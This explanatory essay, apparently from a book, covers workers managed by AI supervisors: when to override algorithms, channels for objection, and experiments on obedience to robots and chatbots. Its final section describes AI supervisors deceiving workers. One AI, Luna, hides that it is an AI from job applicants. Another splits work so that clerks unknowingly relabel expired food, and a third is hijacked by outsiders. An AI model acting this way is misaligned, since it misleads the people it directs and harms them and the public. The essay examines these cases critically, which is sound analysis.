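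Work on forecasting at another large retailer fits this explanation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers improved on the model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and did worse when other people put pressure on them or their incentives were misaligned. American judges deciding on bail have no sales targets, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random.

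However, an average can hide a rare disaster. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe an automatic pricing failure that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. One override that prevents such a failure could offset the losses from many bad overrides. Profit is also the wrong measure of a picker's refusal to lift a crate, because she is the one who could hurt her back.

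Amazon has recently had a similar dispute over who works where. In July 2026 Business Insider reported that warehouse managers were bypassing software that moves staff between areas, according to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. Managers complained that it removed staff after brief dips in the number of packages and took people from areas that urgently needed them. One asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy colleague was better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman who weighed under 100 pounds. Overrides can reflect prejudice as easily as knowledge, and this manager may have known both people's work well or may have been guessing from their age and size.

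According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Amazon's documents also described managers hiding hours by editing time records. This is the worst kind of override for the company, because it makes the data wrong and the manager's reason goes unrecorded. Amazon's planners wanted stricter enforcement because they said they couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers kept changing its decisions. Amazon told Business Insider that it was testing the software at only a few American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions and that the problems weren't widespread.

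The planners had a point about measurement, but enforcement is a damaging way to find errors. Amazon had tried something similar in 2019 with AutoFlow, an earlier staffing program that had once recommended putting half an employee at each of two stations. BloombergQuint quotes a former shipping manager as saying the instructions were to "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". He believed his team would have done better than the software.

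An easier method is to let workers override the system and ask them why. Based on Sun and colleagues' distinction, the company could offer two buttons, "I know something the system doesn't" and "this is too awkward to do", then compare results by reason and type of task. For pricing or stock, it could also block a random sample of overrides and see what happens, but it should not do this when a worker reports a danger, such as a shelf about to fall. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a similar experiment with prices for 32,000 products in 12 countries, though they blocked only human changes that were predicted to do badly.

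### The cost of asking, and who pays it

An override is only one response to a doubtful order. Suppose the AI supervisor tells Amina to load a pallet onto a lorry, and she can see enough to put the probability that the order is wrong at 0.2. Following a wrong order would lose the company $500, while the delay from refusing a right one would lose it $60. Asking would use $5 worth of her time and somebody else's combined.

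| Choice | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Follow | 0.2 × $500 = $100 |
| Refuse | 0.8 × $60 = $48 |
| Ask, if the answer settles the matter | $5 |

Asking is by far the best choice. It is better than following whenever the order has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and better than refusing until that chance reaches about 92%. A routine order that is wrong once in a thousand times costs 50 cents on average to follow, so Amina should follow it without asking.

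The result depends on somebody answering. If Amina gets a timely answer only half the time and refuses when she doesn't, asking costs an average of $5 plus half of $48, or $29. If she follows the order when she gets no timely answer, asking costs an average of $5 plus half of $100, or $55, which is more than the $48 cost of refusing at once. A slow channel can therefore be worse than no channel if workers carry on by default when no answer comes.

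Now suppose the app counts any question or refusal as idle time, and each one costs Amina about $8 in lost bonus. If she follows a wrong order, the company bears most of the loss, but she might be reprimanded or lose a shift, a risk she values at $20 on average. Following the order therefore costs her 0.2 × $20, or $4, while asking or refusing costs her $8. She follows the order, which saves her $4 compared with asking but costs the company $95 more.

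She would keep following the order until she thought it had a 40% chance of being wrong. A careful worker who doubts everything the AI supervisor says would make the same choice, though automation bias might add to the effect.

Removing the charge for pausing works better than punishing workers more for following wrong orders, because asking then costs Amina nothing and following still costs her $4. The charge is rarely an explicit fine, but a lower score, a worse shift the following week or an entry under idle time has the same effect. If the company kept the charge and raised the penalty instead, the penalty would have to exceed $40 before Amina preferred to ask. It would also make her pay for the AI supervisor's mistakes and give her a reason to hide them.

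The calculation also shows why a company shouldn't judge a refusal by how it turned out. At a probability of 0.2, four out of five refusals would prove unnecessary, but refusing would still be better than following the instruction if Amina had nobody to ask. A company that penalises unnecessary refusals would therefore penalise good decisions most of the time.

### Ways to ask, object, stop and appeal

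Amina needs different responses to a missing label, a dangerous load and an unfair score. The arrangement below would suit her warehouse, but no study has tested the times in it, and the law may require more.

| What the worker does | Example | What happens to the work | Who answers, and when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Two groups of pallets say K17. Which one?" | She takes another task | AI supervisor within one minute, or Joan within five | The task stays on hold |
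| Object | "This crate is too heavy for one person" | She leaves out the disputed part | Joan within 15 minutes, with a reason | The assignment lapses |
| Stop work | "Something is leaking in bay 4" | Everyone in the area stops at once | Joan goes there immediately | The area stays closed |
| Appeal | "My score for Tuesday ignores the conveyor jam" | Work continues, but nobody uses the score | A person who didn't make the decision, within five working days | The score can't count against her |

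In every row, silence leads to the safer result. Toyota's assembly lines work similarly. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line keeps moving for a short distance. If the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by a fixed point, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone first, and most calls for help never stop production.

Stopping work for safety should be easier than sending any other response to the AI supervisor. Workers should be able to do it by voice or a physical button as well as through the app, since someone beside a chemical leak may not have a free hand or a signal. They should need only a reasonable belief that something is dangerous, not proof. The AI supervisor can help by clearing the area and redirecting deliveries. But only a person who has checked the area should be able to restart work, because the software may still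 be using a reading from a broken sensor.

The AI supervisor can answer factual questions, which will be most of them, but it shouldn't be able to reject or close an objection. A language model can produce a persuasive reason for almost any order, and a tired worker may give up before the third message. The supervisor also needs limits on what it can agree to, because one as compliant as Luna might accept a worker's assurance that he can manage a 60 kg crate alone. It can let a worker do less without asking Joan, but it can't let him do more than the rules permit.

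Joan can't be there for both shifts, so the company has to name a deputy who can settle objections in the evening and has the authority to let a lorry leave late. If the deputy has to phone Joan for permission every time, the fifteen-minute limit won't be met in practice.

Protecting workers from penalties also means controlling what data the AI supervisor uses. The app should exclude time a worker spends waiting for an answer when it calculates her hourly rate. The AI supervisor also shouldn't see who has asked, objected or stopped work when it allocates shifts. Otherwise it may learn that workers move fewer pallets when they stop often, and give those workers fewer hours. Some workers will misuse the system, for example by reporting a leak every Friday at four. Joan can talk to them about it, but they should be penalized only if there is evidence that they knew the report was false.

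Joan should still see what people ask, grouped by type of order. If six pickers a week ask which group of pallets the AI supervisor means, the assignment needs rewriting. A month without questions is also worth investigating. Twelve workers who each get forty assignments a day receive 9,600 in twenty days. If 1% of those were unclear or wrong, nobody mentioned the problem in any of those 96.

### Speaking up to a machine

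A worker may stay silent even when the channel works well and asking a question has no downside for her. In aviation, the authority gradient is the status difference between a senior and a junior person that makes the junior one reluctant to disagree. When the gradient is steep, useful information doesn't reach the person in command. If there is hardly any gradient, people may argue when somebody has to decide.

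In December 1978, a United Airlines aircraft circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain worked on a problem with the landing gear. The other two crew members knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but neither pressed the point hard enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended training junior crew to be more assertive, and airlines developed what became crew resource management. This training teaches captains to invite disagreement, and junior pilots to state the fact, say why it worries them, propose an action, and become more direct if the captain doesn't respond. Some airlines tell junior pilots to take control after two unanswered challenges. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and navigation equipment also improved, so we can't tell from the accident record alone how much the training contributed.

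The Tupolev's copilot over Überlingen said, "It says climb," but he didn't say that descending was dangerous or that they should climb. The investigation doesn't establish that status held him back, but the training tries to get people to add that kind of warning and recommendation.

Under an AI supervisor, some causes of the gradient disappear. Software can't lose face or hold a grudge in the ordinary sense, and Amina can question it in a private message without interrupting anyone. The baristas in Stockholm might have hesitated to put up a Hall of Shame about a human boss. But a message to the AI supervisor may stay on file for years, and Amina doesn't know who will read it. She also can't judge its mood or wait for a good moment. Disagreeing with it may also feel like disagreeing with the company that installed it.

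No experiment cited here compares how readily workers object to a human and to an AI supervisor. The nearest evidence is Tong and colleagues' survey of debt collectors, who trusted feedback less when it was labelled as an AI's, which should make objecting easier, but also feared more for their jobs, which should make it harder. A worker may therefore think an order is wrong and still keep quiet. Workers' reluctance to object probably depends less on the software's manner than on what it controls and who backs its decisions. The baristas could mock an AI manager for ordering too many tomatoes, but they might have been more careful if it could cut their hours without anyone checking.

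Aviation's remedy can't be copied in full, because there is no captain to train to listen. The company can program the AI supervisor to ask "Can you see anything that makes this unsafe?" before an unusual job, but workers will trust the question only if they have seen someone raise an objection without being penalized. Joan could tell the staff that she runs drills, then hold one each month. She would have the AI supervisor send a harmless wrong order, such as moving pallets to a bay that is already full, and wait to see who objects. She would then thank that person in front of the others and check that the objection hasn't lowered their score.

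## Why people follow wrong instructions from machines, and when they refuse

The AI supervisor tells Amina to load a pallet onto the Bristol lorry. The pallet is labelled "Leeds", but she loads it anyway. How her employer can best prevent a repeat depends on why she followed the instruction.

The worker may have trusted the system's competence and concluded from the label that the AI supervisor had information about a change of route. If the cause was automation bias, she never compared the label with the order, because the machine seemed to have already made the decision. She may also have thought the instruction was wrong but obeyed it because the AI supervisor was entitled to give it, or because she feared losing a bonus or a shift if she refused.

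The employer can tell these apart by changing one thing and seeing whether she still loads the pallet.

| Cause | Did she notice the label? | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | Yes, and she thought the system knew better | Show her that three of its last ten changes of route were mistakes | She starts to refuse or ask |
| Automation bias | No | Make her type in the destination on the label before loading | She notices the conflict, though her opinion of the system is the same |
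| Obedience to authority | Yes, and she thought the order was wrong | Send the same words as a suggestion from software with no authority over her | She ignores it |
| Fear of penalty | Yes, and she thought the order was wrong | Guarantee that refusing won't affect her pay or shifts, and keep the promise | She refuses |

The causes overlap in practice. A worker who trusts the system has a good reason to check less, and an inattentive worker may look harder if the system has often been wrong. Still, asking the worker the same day whether she saw the label distinguishes automation bias from the other three causes, if she has no reason to lie.

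Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the machine hasn't reported it. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and acting on a wrong instruction an error of commission. In the supermarket stockroom, the failed sensor showed 4 degrees, so the AI supervisor raised no alarm about the warm cold room. A clerk who took the lack of an alarm as proof that the room was cold would have let the milk spoil. Amina can question an order she has been given, but nothing prompts the clerk to look at the dial. Checks at fixed times protect against errors of omission because people make them whether or not the software has reported a problem. The experiments below all gave people an instruction or an answer, so they measure errors of commission and reveal little about errors of omission.

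### Following a faulty robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on following a faulty machine took place in an office building that researchers filled with artificial smoke. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each participant first followed a robot to a conference room. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

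The participant then shut the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was outside, lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs above it.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers also tried other failures on smaller groups, 16 people in all. Based on R&D World's totals for all 42 participants, 11 of these 16 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. An experimenter had told some of the 11 that the robot had broken down, and some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

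Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people followed the robot because they trusted its competence. In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), he said that people seemed to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do". The same account also suggests a different cause, that the robot may have become an authority figure. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also raised the possibility that participants guessed they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to finish the experiment. Only about a third reportedly noticed the doorway they had come in by, so the robot may have looked like the only guide available to the rest.

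The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed only the robot's record. By the test in the table, though, competence alone fits badly. Someone who followed the robot because it seemed reliable should have hesitated after watching it go round in circles. People did hesitate in computer simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used a virtual maze in which participants chose whether to take a robot's guidance, and Georgia Tech's account of the smoke experiment reports that participants in simulations didn't trust a robot that had already made mistakes. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) acknowledge in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that their experiments partly conflict with their own theory of trust.

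Only an error during the emergency itself reliably put some people off following the machine in the smoke. This is a reason to doubt that a bad experience last week will make warehouse workers careful today, especially when a lorry is waiting.

### Ordered to rename 5,000 files

Researchers at the University of Manitoba studied obedience by having an experimenter, either a man or a small humanoid robot, give people plainly pointless work (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, *Placing robots in positions of authority*, 2013). The work lasted up to 80 minutes and included changing the extensions of hundreds of files by hand, singing at different pitches and clicking repeatedly on an icon (UM Today, *Aye, robot*, 2014). When a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter pressed them to continue.

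According to Vice's *A robot made me do it*, 46% of people kept working to the end for the robot and 86% for the man. That is 6 of 13 people and 12 of 14. With groups that small, the true gap could be much narrower or wider than 40 points. UM Today told readers that they would obey robots as predictably as humans, but the figures suggest the opposite.

The behavior of the 46% fits obedience to authority, because participants objected and then complied even though there was no real penalty for leaving. In CTV News' *Would you take orders from a robot*, a participant told that the next set will contain 5,000 files answers, "Pass. Next task." The lead researcher, James Young, had expected many people to walk out, but they argued with the robot and carried on. Trust in competence can't explain the 46%, as no special knowledge could make the renaming worthwhile. Automation bias can't either, since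 the participants knew what they were doing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being a machine, however, because the man was 27 and wore a lab coat, while the robot was knee-high and had a high-pitched voice. People might have obeyed a taller robot with a deeper voice more often. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) varied the robot's body and whether participants thought it acted by itself or under remote control. They found no effect of either on obedience, and about half the participants kept going for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority people thought the robot had.

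If that is right, the 46% figure may be a poor guide to workplaces. A knee-high robot in a university laboratory gets a little authority from the researchers, whereas an AI supervisor is backed by the employer and may also control next week's shifts.

### Ordered to cut a single parent's pay

In a third group of experiments, the instruction was unethical. The researchers recruited 1,701 people online and asked most of them to imagine being a personnel officer at a company in financial trouble. The officer had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old single parent. After the participant named a figure, a supervisor ordered a cut of $4,151, saying that single parents take more sick days. Half the participants in the first experiment had a human supervisor, and half had an AI program called CompNet. In the story, the supervisor controlled the officer's evaluation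 and promotions.

The researchers measured how far people moved from their own first figure towards the supervisor's. If the supervisor proposed $4,150, someone who first proposed $1,000 and moved 24% of the way would end at $1,756.

| Experiment | People | Movement for a human supervisor | Movement for an AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined pay cut, written order | 491 | 31% | 24% |
| 2. Same cut, spoken order | 443 | 37% | 27% for a basic AI, 27% for one described as having emotions |
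| 3. Same cut, two kinds of human | 447 | 42% for a thoughtful and empathetic one, 26% for one lacking both qualities | 27% |
| 4. A partner's bonus, apparently real | 320 | 40% | 29% |

The fourth experiment answered the objection that imaginary pay cuts cost nothing. Participants believed they were setting a bonus for a real partner, and the supervisor told them to give only 8 cents because single parents of young children are tired and distracted. The gap was about the same. (Everyone received the full bonus in the end.)

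The researchers think people give more moral weight to a supervisor who seems to have a mind, meaning the ability to plan and feel. The third experiment supports this, because people followed a cold and shortsighted human no more than they followed the AI. The second supports it less, because people followed an AI with a human name, a human voice and supposed emotions no more than the basic AI, even though they rated it as having more of a mind.

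In an exploratory result from the first experiment, people who generally follow their superiors without dissent showed an especially large gap between their obedience to the human supervisor and to the AI supervisor. Their habit of obeying human bosses seems to have transferred only partly to software. It may transfer more fully once people have worked under an AI supervisor for a year.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow *ethical* recommendations less when they come from an AI supervisor, because they worry less about its opinion of them. Reluctance to obey an AI therefore shouldn't be treated as a moral safeguard. An AI supervisor that told the personnel officer to protect Jamie's pay might also have had less influence than a human one. Xu and colleagues raised compliance by making the AI more humanlike,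 which is hard to reconcile with the second experiment on pay cuts. The results may differ because of the kind of instruction or how each team made its AI seem human.

### Why the robot in the smoke had more success

Nearly everyone followed the evacuation robot, fewer than half obeyed the robot with the files, and people moved only about a quarter of the way towards CompNet's figure. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a machine can have a lot of influence and still have less than a person would. The evacuation experiment had no human guide, so it can't show that people follow machines more readily than humans. A person pointing down the same corridor might have persuaded just as many people. The other two experiments did include a human for comparison, and in both the machine had less influence.

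Participants also differed in what they knew. Those in the smoke had little time, and the robot might well have known where the fire was. The people renaming files could judge the task as well as the robot could, and no one needs extra information to see what is wrong with docking someone's pay for having a child. Most plausibly, people defer to a machine on facts they can't easily check, and rely more on themselves when judging whether something is worth doing or fair. No experiment here compared the two kinds of judgment, so this remains a hypothesis.

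If this holds for AI supervisors, workers will complain about a silly or unjust order but quietly carry out one based on a wrong stock record. The baristas in Stockholm knew what happens to eggs in a high-speed oven, but Amina doesn't know which lorry is going where. She is therefore most likely to follow the software's wrong instructions when they are about lorries.

### Accepting a chatbot's answers

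The newest large experiments used a language model, but only as an adviser that participants could ignore. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this sort, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

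In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with confidence and a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
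| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

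The 79.8% overstates how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people often give to such puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who would have answered "ten cents" anyway counts as having followed the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, its wrong answers reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per hundred consultations. That is a large effect, but it means the chatbot misled only about a third of the people who followed it.

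The researchers also inferred how closely participants scrutinized the AI's answer from the answers they gave. They therefore couldn't distinguish a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing from one who copied the number. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its mistakes, so trust in its competence was probably a cause, as well as automation bias.

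Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as important for anyone who manages people. They apply best to a manager who asks a chatbot whom to promote, because the participants also chose to ask, could reject the answer and faced no boss. Anthropic's study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations also concerns advice, since its users chose to consult a chatbot. The Manitoba and pay-cut experiments measured responses to orders. The evacuation robot falls between advice and orders, because it gave directions but could not punish anyone. CompNet comes closest to an AI manager, but it sent scripted messages to people paid about a dollar to take part. None of these experiments placed paid employees under a language model that gave them wrong orders and controlled their shifts.

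### What reduces wrong compliance

The remedy with the clearest measured effect is to tell people immediately whether they were right and reward them for correct answers. In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave a randomly chosen group of participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, which suggests they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general.

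Even so, the group with rewards and feedback followed more than half of the wrong answers. The study can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, or whether it would last beyond a session of seven puzzles. At work, nobody usually knows straight away which orders were wrong, so an employer who wants to give this kind of feedback has to create cases with a known answer.

These experiments don't show that explanations, a popular remedy, work. Every wrong answer from Shaw and Nave's chatbot came with an explanation, and people still followed about four in five in the first study. No group received answers without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped or made things worse. Explanations are most likely to help when they contain something the worker can check. "This pallet goes to Bristol because the Leeds road is closed" gives Amina a fact to ask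 about, unlike "this is the optimal allocation."

The researchers also did not test a version of the chatbot that expressed uncertainty; it always sounded sure. A warning such as "60% sure" would help only if it were accurate, because workers can't use stated confidence to tell right orders from wrong ones if the system sounds equally sure of both. Asking workers how sure they are is only a weak check. In the third study, people who were more confident about an answer were somewhat more likely to be right, but they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

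The experiments don't test training directly either. Watching the robot get lost gave participants a short lesson in its limits, but it made no difference to what they did when there was smoke. Practice with immediate feedback has better support, for the reasons given above. The effect of training can also wear off if the machine is good at regaining people's trust. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot that had made a mistake could restore trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving people another reason to trust it. These methods worked when the robot used them while asking people to follow it again, but failed straight after the error. An AI supervisor can apologise fluently whether or not anybody has fixed the fault, so the company should let it say the fault is fixed only after a person has confirmed this.

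A forced delay, such as a button that stays grey for ten seconds, may not do much to prevent thoughtless compliance. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's second study, which gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others no limit. When people asked the chatbot for help and got a wrong answer, those with unlimited time followed it 74.6% of the time, and those with 30 seconds followed it 72.3% of the time. Extra time helped people solve the puzzles, but by itself it did little to make them reject the chatbot's mistakes. The comparison isn't clean, since some people in the 30-second group will have run out of time before answering. A delay would probably do more if the worker had to use it to look at something, for example by typing in the destination on the label.

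None of this helps a worker who already knows the order is wrong and is afraid to refuse. The company has to make sure she loses nothing by asking and make clear that it will back her. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* describes research in which employees felt able to refuse an unethical request when they knew that higher management would support them. The research concerned human supervisors, but if the same is true of AI supervisors, a brief assurance of support from Joan may help the worker more than a redesign of the app.

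### Planting wrong instructions

An employer can find out which of these results apply to its own staff by sending out a few harmless wrong instructions and counting how many people follow them. This test has a different purpose from Joan's monthly drill, which teaches people that objecting is safe.

Suppose the warehouse plants one wrong order a day for 40 working days. Each tells a worker to load a dummy pallet onto a different lorry from the one on its label, and a colleague at the loading bay then removes it. With 12 workers each getting about 40 assignments a day, that is about one order in 480, so the test hardly disturbs the work. An ordinary program, rather than the AI supervisor, should insert the planted orders and pass any questions about them to Joan. Otherwise a worker might ask the AI supervisor about an order it never issued, and its answer would spoil the result.

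Workers load the dummy pallet in 14 of 40 planted orders, or 35%. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 50%, so the company knows the problem is serious but not whether it affects one planted order in four or one in two. This interval assumes that the 40 results are independent. If two workers account for ten of the 14, the uncertainty is greater, and the problem may lie more in those two workers' training or working conditions than in the warehouse as a whole.

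The company should also count how often workers refuse correct instructions that look odd, such as an order to load a Leeds pallet onto the Bristol lorry because a road is closed. Otherwise, a workforce that refused everything would get a perfect score. Suppose workers refuse 2 of 40 such orders at first. Joan then gives a stern talk about checking labels. In the next round, workers follow only 4 of the 40 planted wrong orders, but they refuse 12 of the 40 correct ones.

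Whether the talk helped depends on how often odd-looking orders are wrong in normal work. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 such orders are wrong and, as before, following a wrong order costs $500 and refusing a right one costs $60. The talk would prevent two or three wrong loads, saving about $1,250, but cause about 250 needless refusals, costing almost $15,000. At these costs, it would save money only if more than about 11% of odd-looking orders were wrong. If workers asked a question, at $5 each time, instead of refusing those 250 orders, the talk would roughly break even. The company should therefore record questions and refusals separately.

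The same test can help find the cause. For a random half of the planted orders, the app could require the worker to type in the destination on the label before loading. If far fewer people load the pallet with this step, most of those who load it without the step are probably not looking at the label. With only 20 orders in each half, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could be due to chance, so a small warehouse would need several rounds. To test for omission, the company could leave a dummy crate with a broken seal where people pass it, have the AI supervisor raise no alert, and count how many people report it.

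Testing staff in this way deceives them, and employees are less free to walk away than laboratory volunteers. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues, who ran the Manitoba experiments, took the problem seriously enough to propose guidelines for studies of obedience to robots. The volunteers in the smoke experiment did not know its real purpose when they walked into the hallway, and an employer shouldn't hide a test's purpose from staff in the same way.

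In a fair version, the company first tells workers, and any representatives they have, that planted orders will arrive during a certain period, what they are for and who will see the results. It need not reveal in advance which orders are planted. Later the same day, it should privately tell each worker which of their orders were planted and show them the clue they could have used. This is also the kind of feedback that worked for Shaw and Nave. Joan should see the results by type of order, not by name. If she needs to know whether a few people account for most of the errors, someone outside the chain of command can check. Nobody should lose pay or shifts over a planted order, and the AI supervisor should never receive the results.

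A planted order must also be harmless if the worker follows it exactly and nobody steps in. It can't involve heavy lifting, chemicals or blocked exits. It also can't be a fake emergency, because a worker who has been through three staged leaks may respond slowly to a real one.

Announcing the test will make people more careful than usual, so the 35% is probably lower than the everyday rate. A crew member in Lee and colleagues' study saw something similar after inspections. A long testing period with few planted orders reduces this effect. What remains of it is acceptable to the company, because people are still reading the labels, even if they do so only in case the order is a test.

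## When the AI supervisor misleads workers

Suppose Amina does question the order to load the Leeds pallet onto the Bristol lorry. The AI supervisor replies that the Leeds road is closed, so she loads the pallet. If the road is open, asking has only made her more confident in a wrong order. The right protection depends on why the answer was false. If the AI supervisor was using an old traffic report, it needs more recent data. If a thief is using it to steal the pallet, Amina can't rely on its answer to her next question either, because he can make that up too.

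### Five ways to end up with a false belief

| Case | What the worker wrongly believes | Where the falsehood arises | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A fact about the job, such as that a road is closed | A broken sensor, an old record or something the AI made up | No |
| Hidden AI | That a person is giving the orders | What the AI says about itself, or how a company or marketplace presents it | Yes, though workers can get the same impression by accident |
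| Hidden purpose | That the task has an ordinary purpose | Whoever knows the real purpose and withholds it | Yes |
| Split job | That the whole job is harmless because her part is | The way the job is divided, even if every statement to her is true | No |
| Hijack | That the order comes from her employer | An outsider who has taken control of the AI supervisor | Yes, on the outsider's part |

A language model's intent is hard to determine, but a practical test is whether it would have told the truth if the truth had served its goal equally well. An AI supervisor relying on an old traffic report would say the road was closed no matter who benefited. Luna, by contrast, didn't disclose in job adverts that it was an AI because it expected this to put off good applicants. The intent can also be a person's. A company might give its AI supervisor a cover story, which the AI then passes on without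 any sign that it is false.

Splitting a job among workers can do harm even if no one is trying to hide anything. Suppose the supermarket's AI supervisor gives too much weight to the part of its goal about wasting little food. It asks one clerk to peel the labels off some crates of yoghurt, another to print labels with a later date, and a third to stick them on. Each clerk can think of an innocent reason for the task, but together they have put out-of-date yoghurt back on sale. The clerks can't tell whether the AI supervisor divided the work this way only because three of them were free or because a clerk who saw the whole plan would refuse.

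### Abusive tasks on RentAHuman

The three clerks can compare what they were told, but someone hired online for a single errand usually can't. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026 and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people available for work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent there usually works for a company or developer who has connected it to the site.

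In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 task offers that were publicly visible on 20 February. Two people separately judged whether each offer raised a security concern, then sorted those that did into six classes. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.86 on whether an offer raised a concern and 0.81 on its class. When they couldn't agree on whether an offer raised a concern, they counted the offer as harmless.

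| Class of abuse | Offers |
|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk for someone else | 8 |
| Posing as another person at work or in interviews | 4 |
| Gathering or verifying information about places and people | 12 |
| Paid follows and comments on social media | 5 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 |
| Sign-ups that earn someone else a referral bonus | 5 |

These figures don't measure how many workers were misled. One offer paid $60 an hour for someone to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile, and required discretion. Anyone who accepted would have known roughly what they were doing. The information-gathering tasks are closer to having a hidden purpose, but they may not be abuse. In seven of them, workers had to phone an organisation and report what they learned, such as a public library's opening hours. A mapping company might want the same information.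 The coders also flagged an offer to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. They flagged such tasks because of what they could be used for, and the workers had no way to find out what they were actually for.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a similar task that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it, although the offer included no reason for it. The task may have been a joke, an art project or a test of whether people would turn up.

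Mehta and Deshkumar propose that the marketplace screen offers with seven simple rules, based on signs such as shared passwords, demands for secrecy, requests to communicate or pay outside the platform, and large numbers of badly paid openings. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 offers. The coders considered 51 of these abusive, and the other was harmless.

The rules would probably do worse elsewhere. The researchers wrote them after labelling these same offers and didn't test them on any others. They also added two borderline offers to the abuse count after the rules had flagged them. The six classes account for at most 35 of the 51 abusive offers. The rules still look simple enough to try, but a fair test would apply them unchanged to a later month's offers. Even if they passed, they would catch only clumsy wording, because a poster who knows the rules can rewrite the offer.

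### Who chose the task?

Of the 303 offers, 99 came through channels that let software post a task without anyone filling in the web form. Of these, 52 came through the site's programming interface and 47 through MCP, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?* concluded that AI agents "seem to be initiating around a third of the posted jobs".

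The channel doesn't show whether an AI or a person chose the task. A person can write twenty tasks in a spreadsheet and have a short script post them all, with no AI involved. A person can also tell a coding assistant to hire a tester, and then an AI posts the offer for a task that a person chose. Mehta and Deshkumar found good evidence of automation, such as one account that posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart. But this is evidence of how the offers reached the site, and only weak evidence of who decided what the workers should do. The count can also miss tasks chosen by an AI, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like a person using the form. The true number of AI-chosen tasks could therefore be higher or lower than 99.

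The site's labels don't establish who posts the listings either. In February, 300 of the 303 offers were labelled "human", including all 99 from programmatic channels. In October, the founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The researcher Iman YeckehZaare had counted 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled "human", 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 "other", but warned that nobody can verify these labels from the public data. Liteplo may well be right, but the labels are weak support for his claim.

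If the form says "human" by default, workers can therefore believe that a person hired them when an AI did, even though nobody tried to deceive them. They can also believe that an AI hired them when a person did. A worker stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign saying "An AI hired me for this job," but by Pérez Colomé's account, the artist Peter Weiler had made the offer. The worker would probably gain more from knowing the name of the person or company responsible than from an accurate "human" or "AI" label, because only a person or company can answer a complaint or pay a missing wage.

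### A worker asks whether he is dealing with a robot

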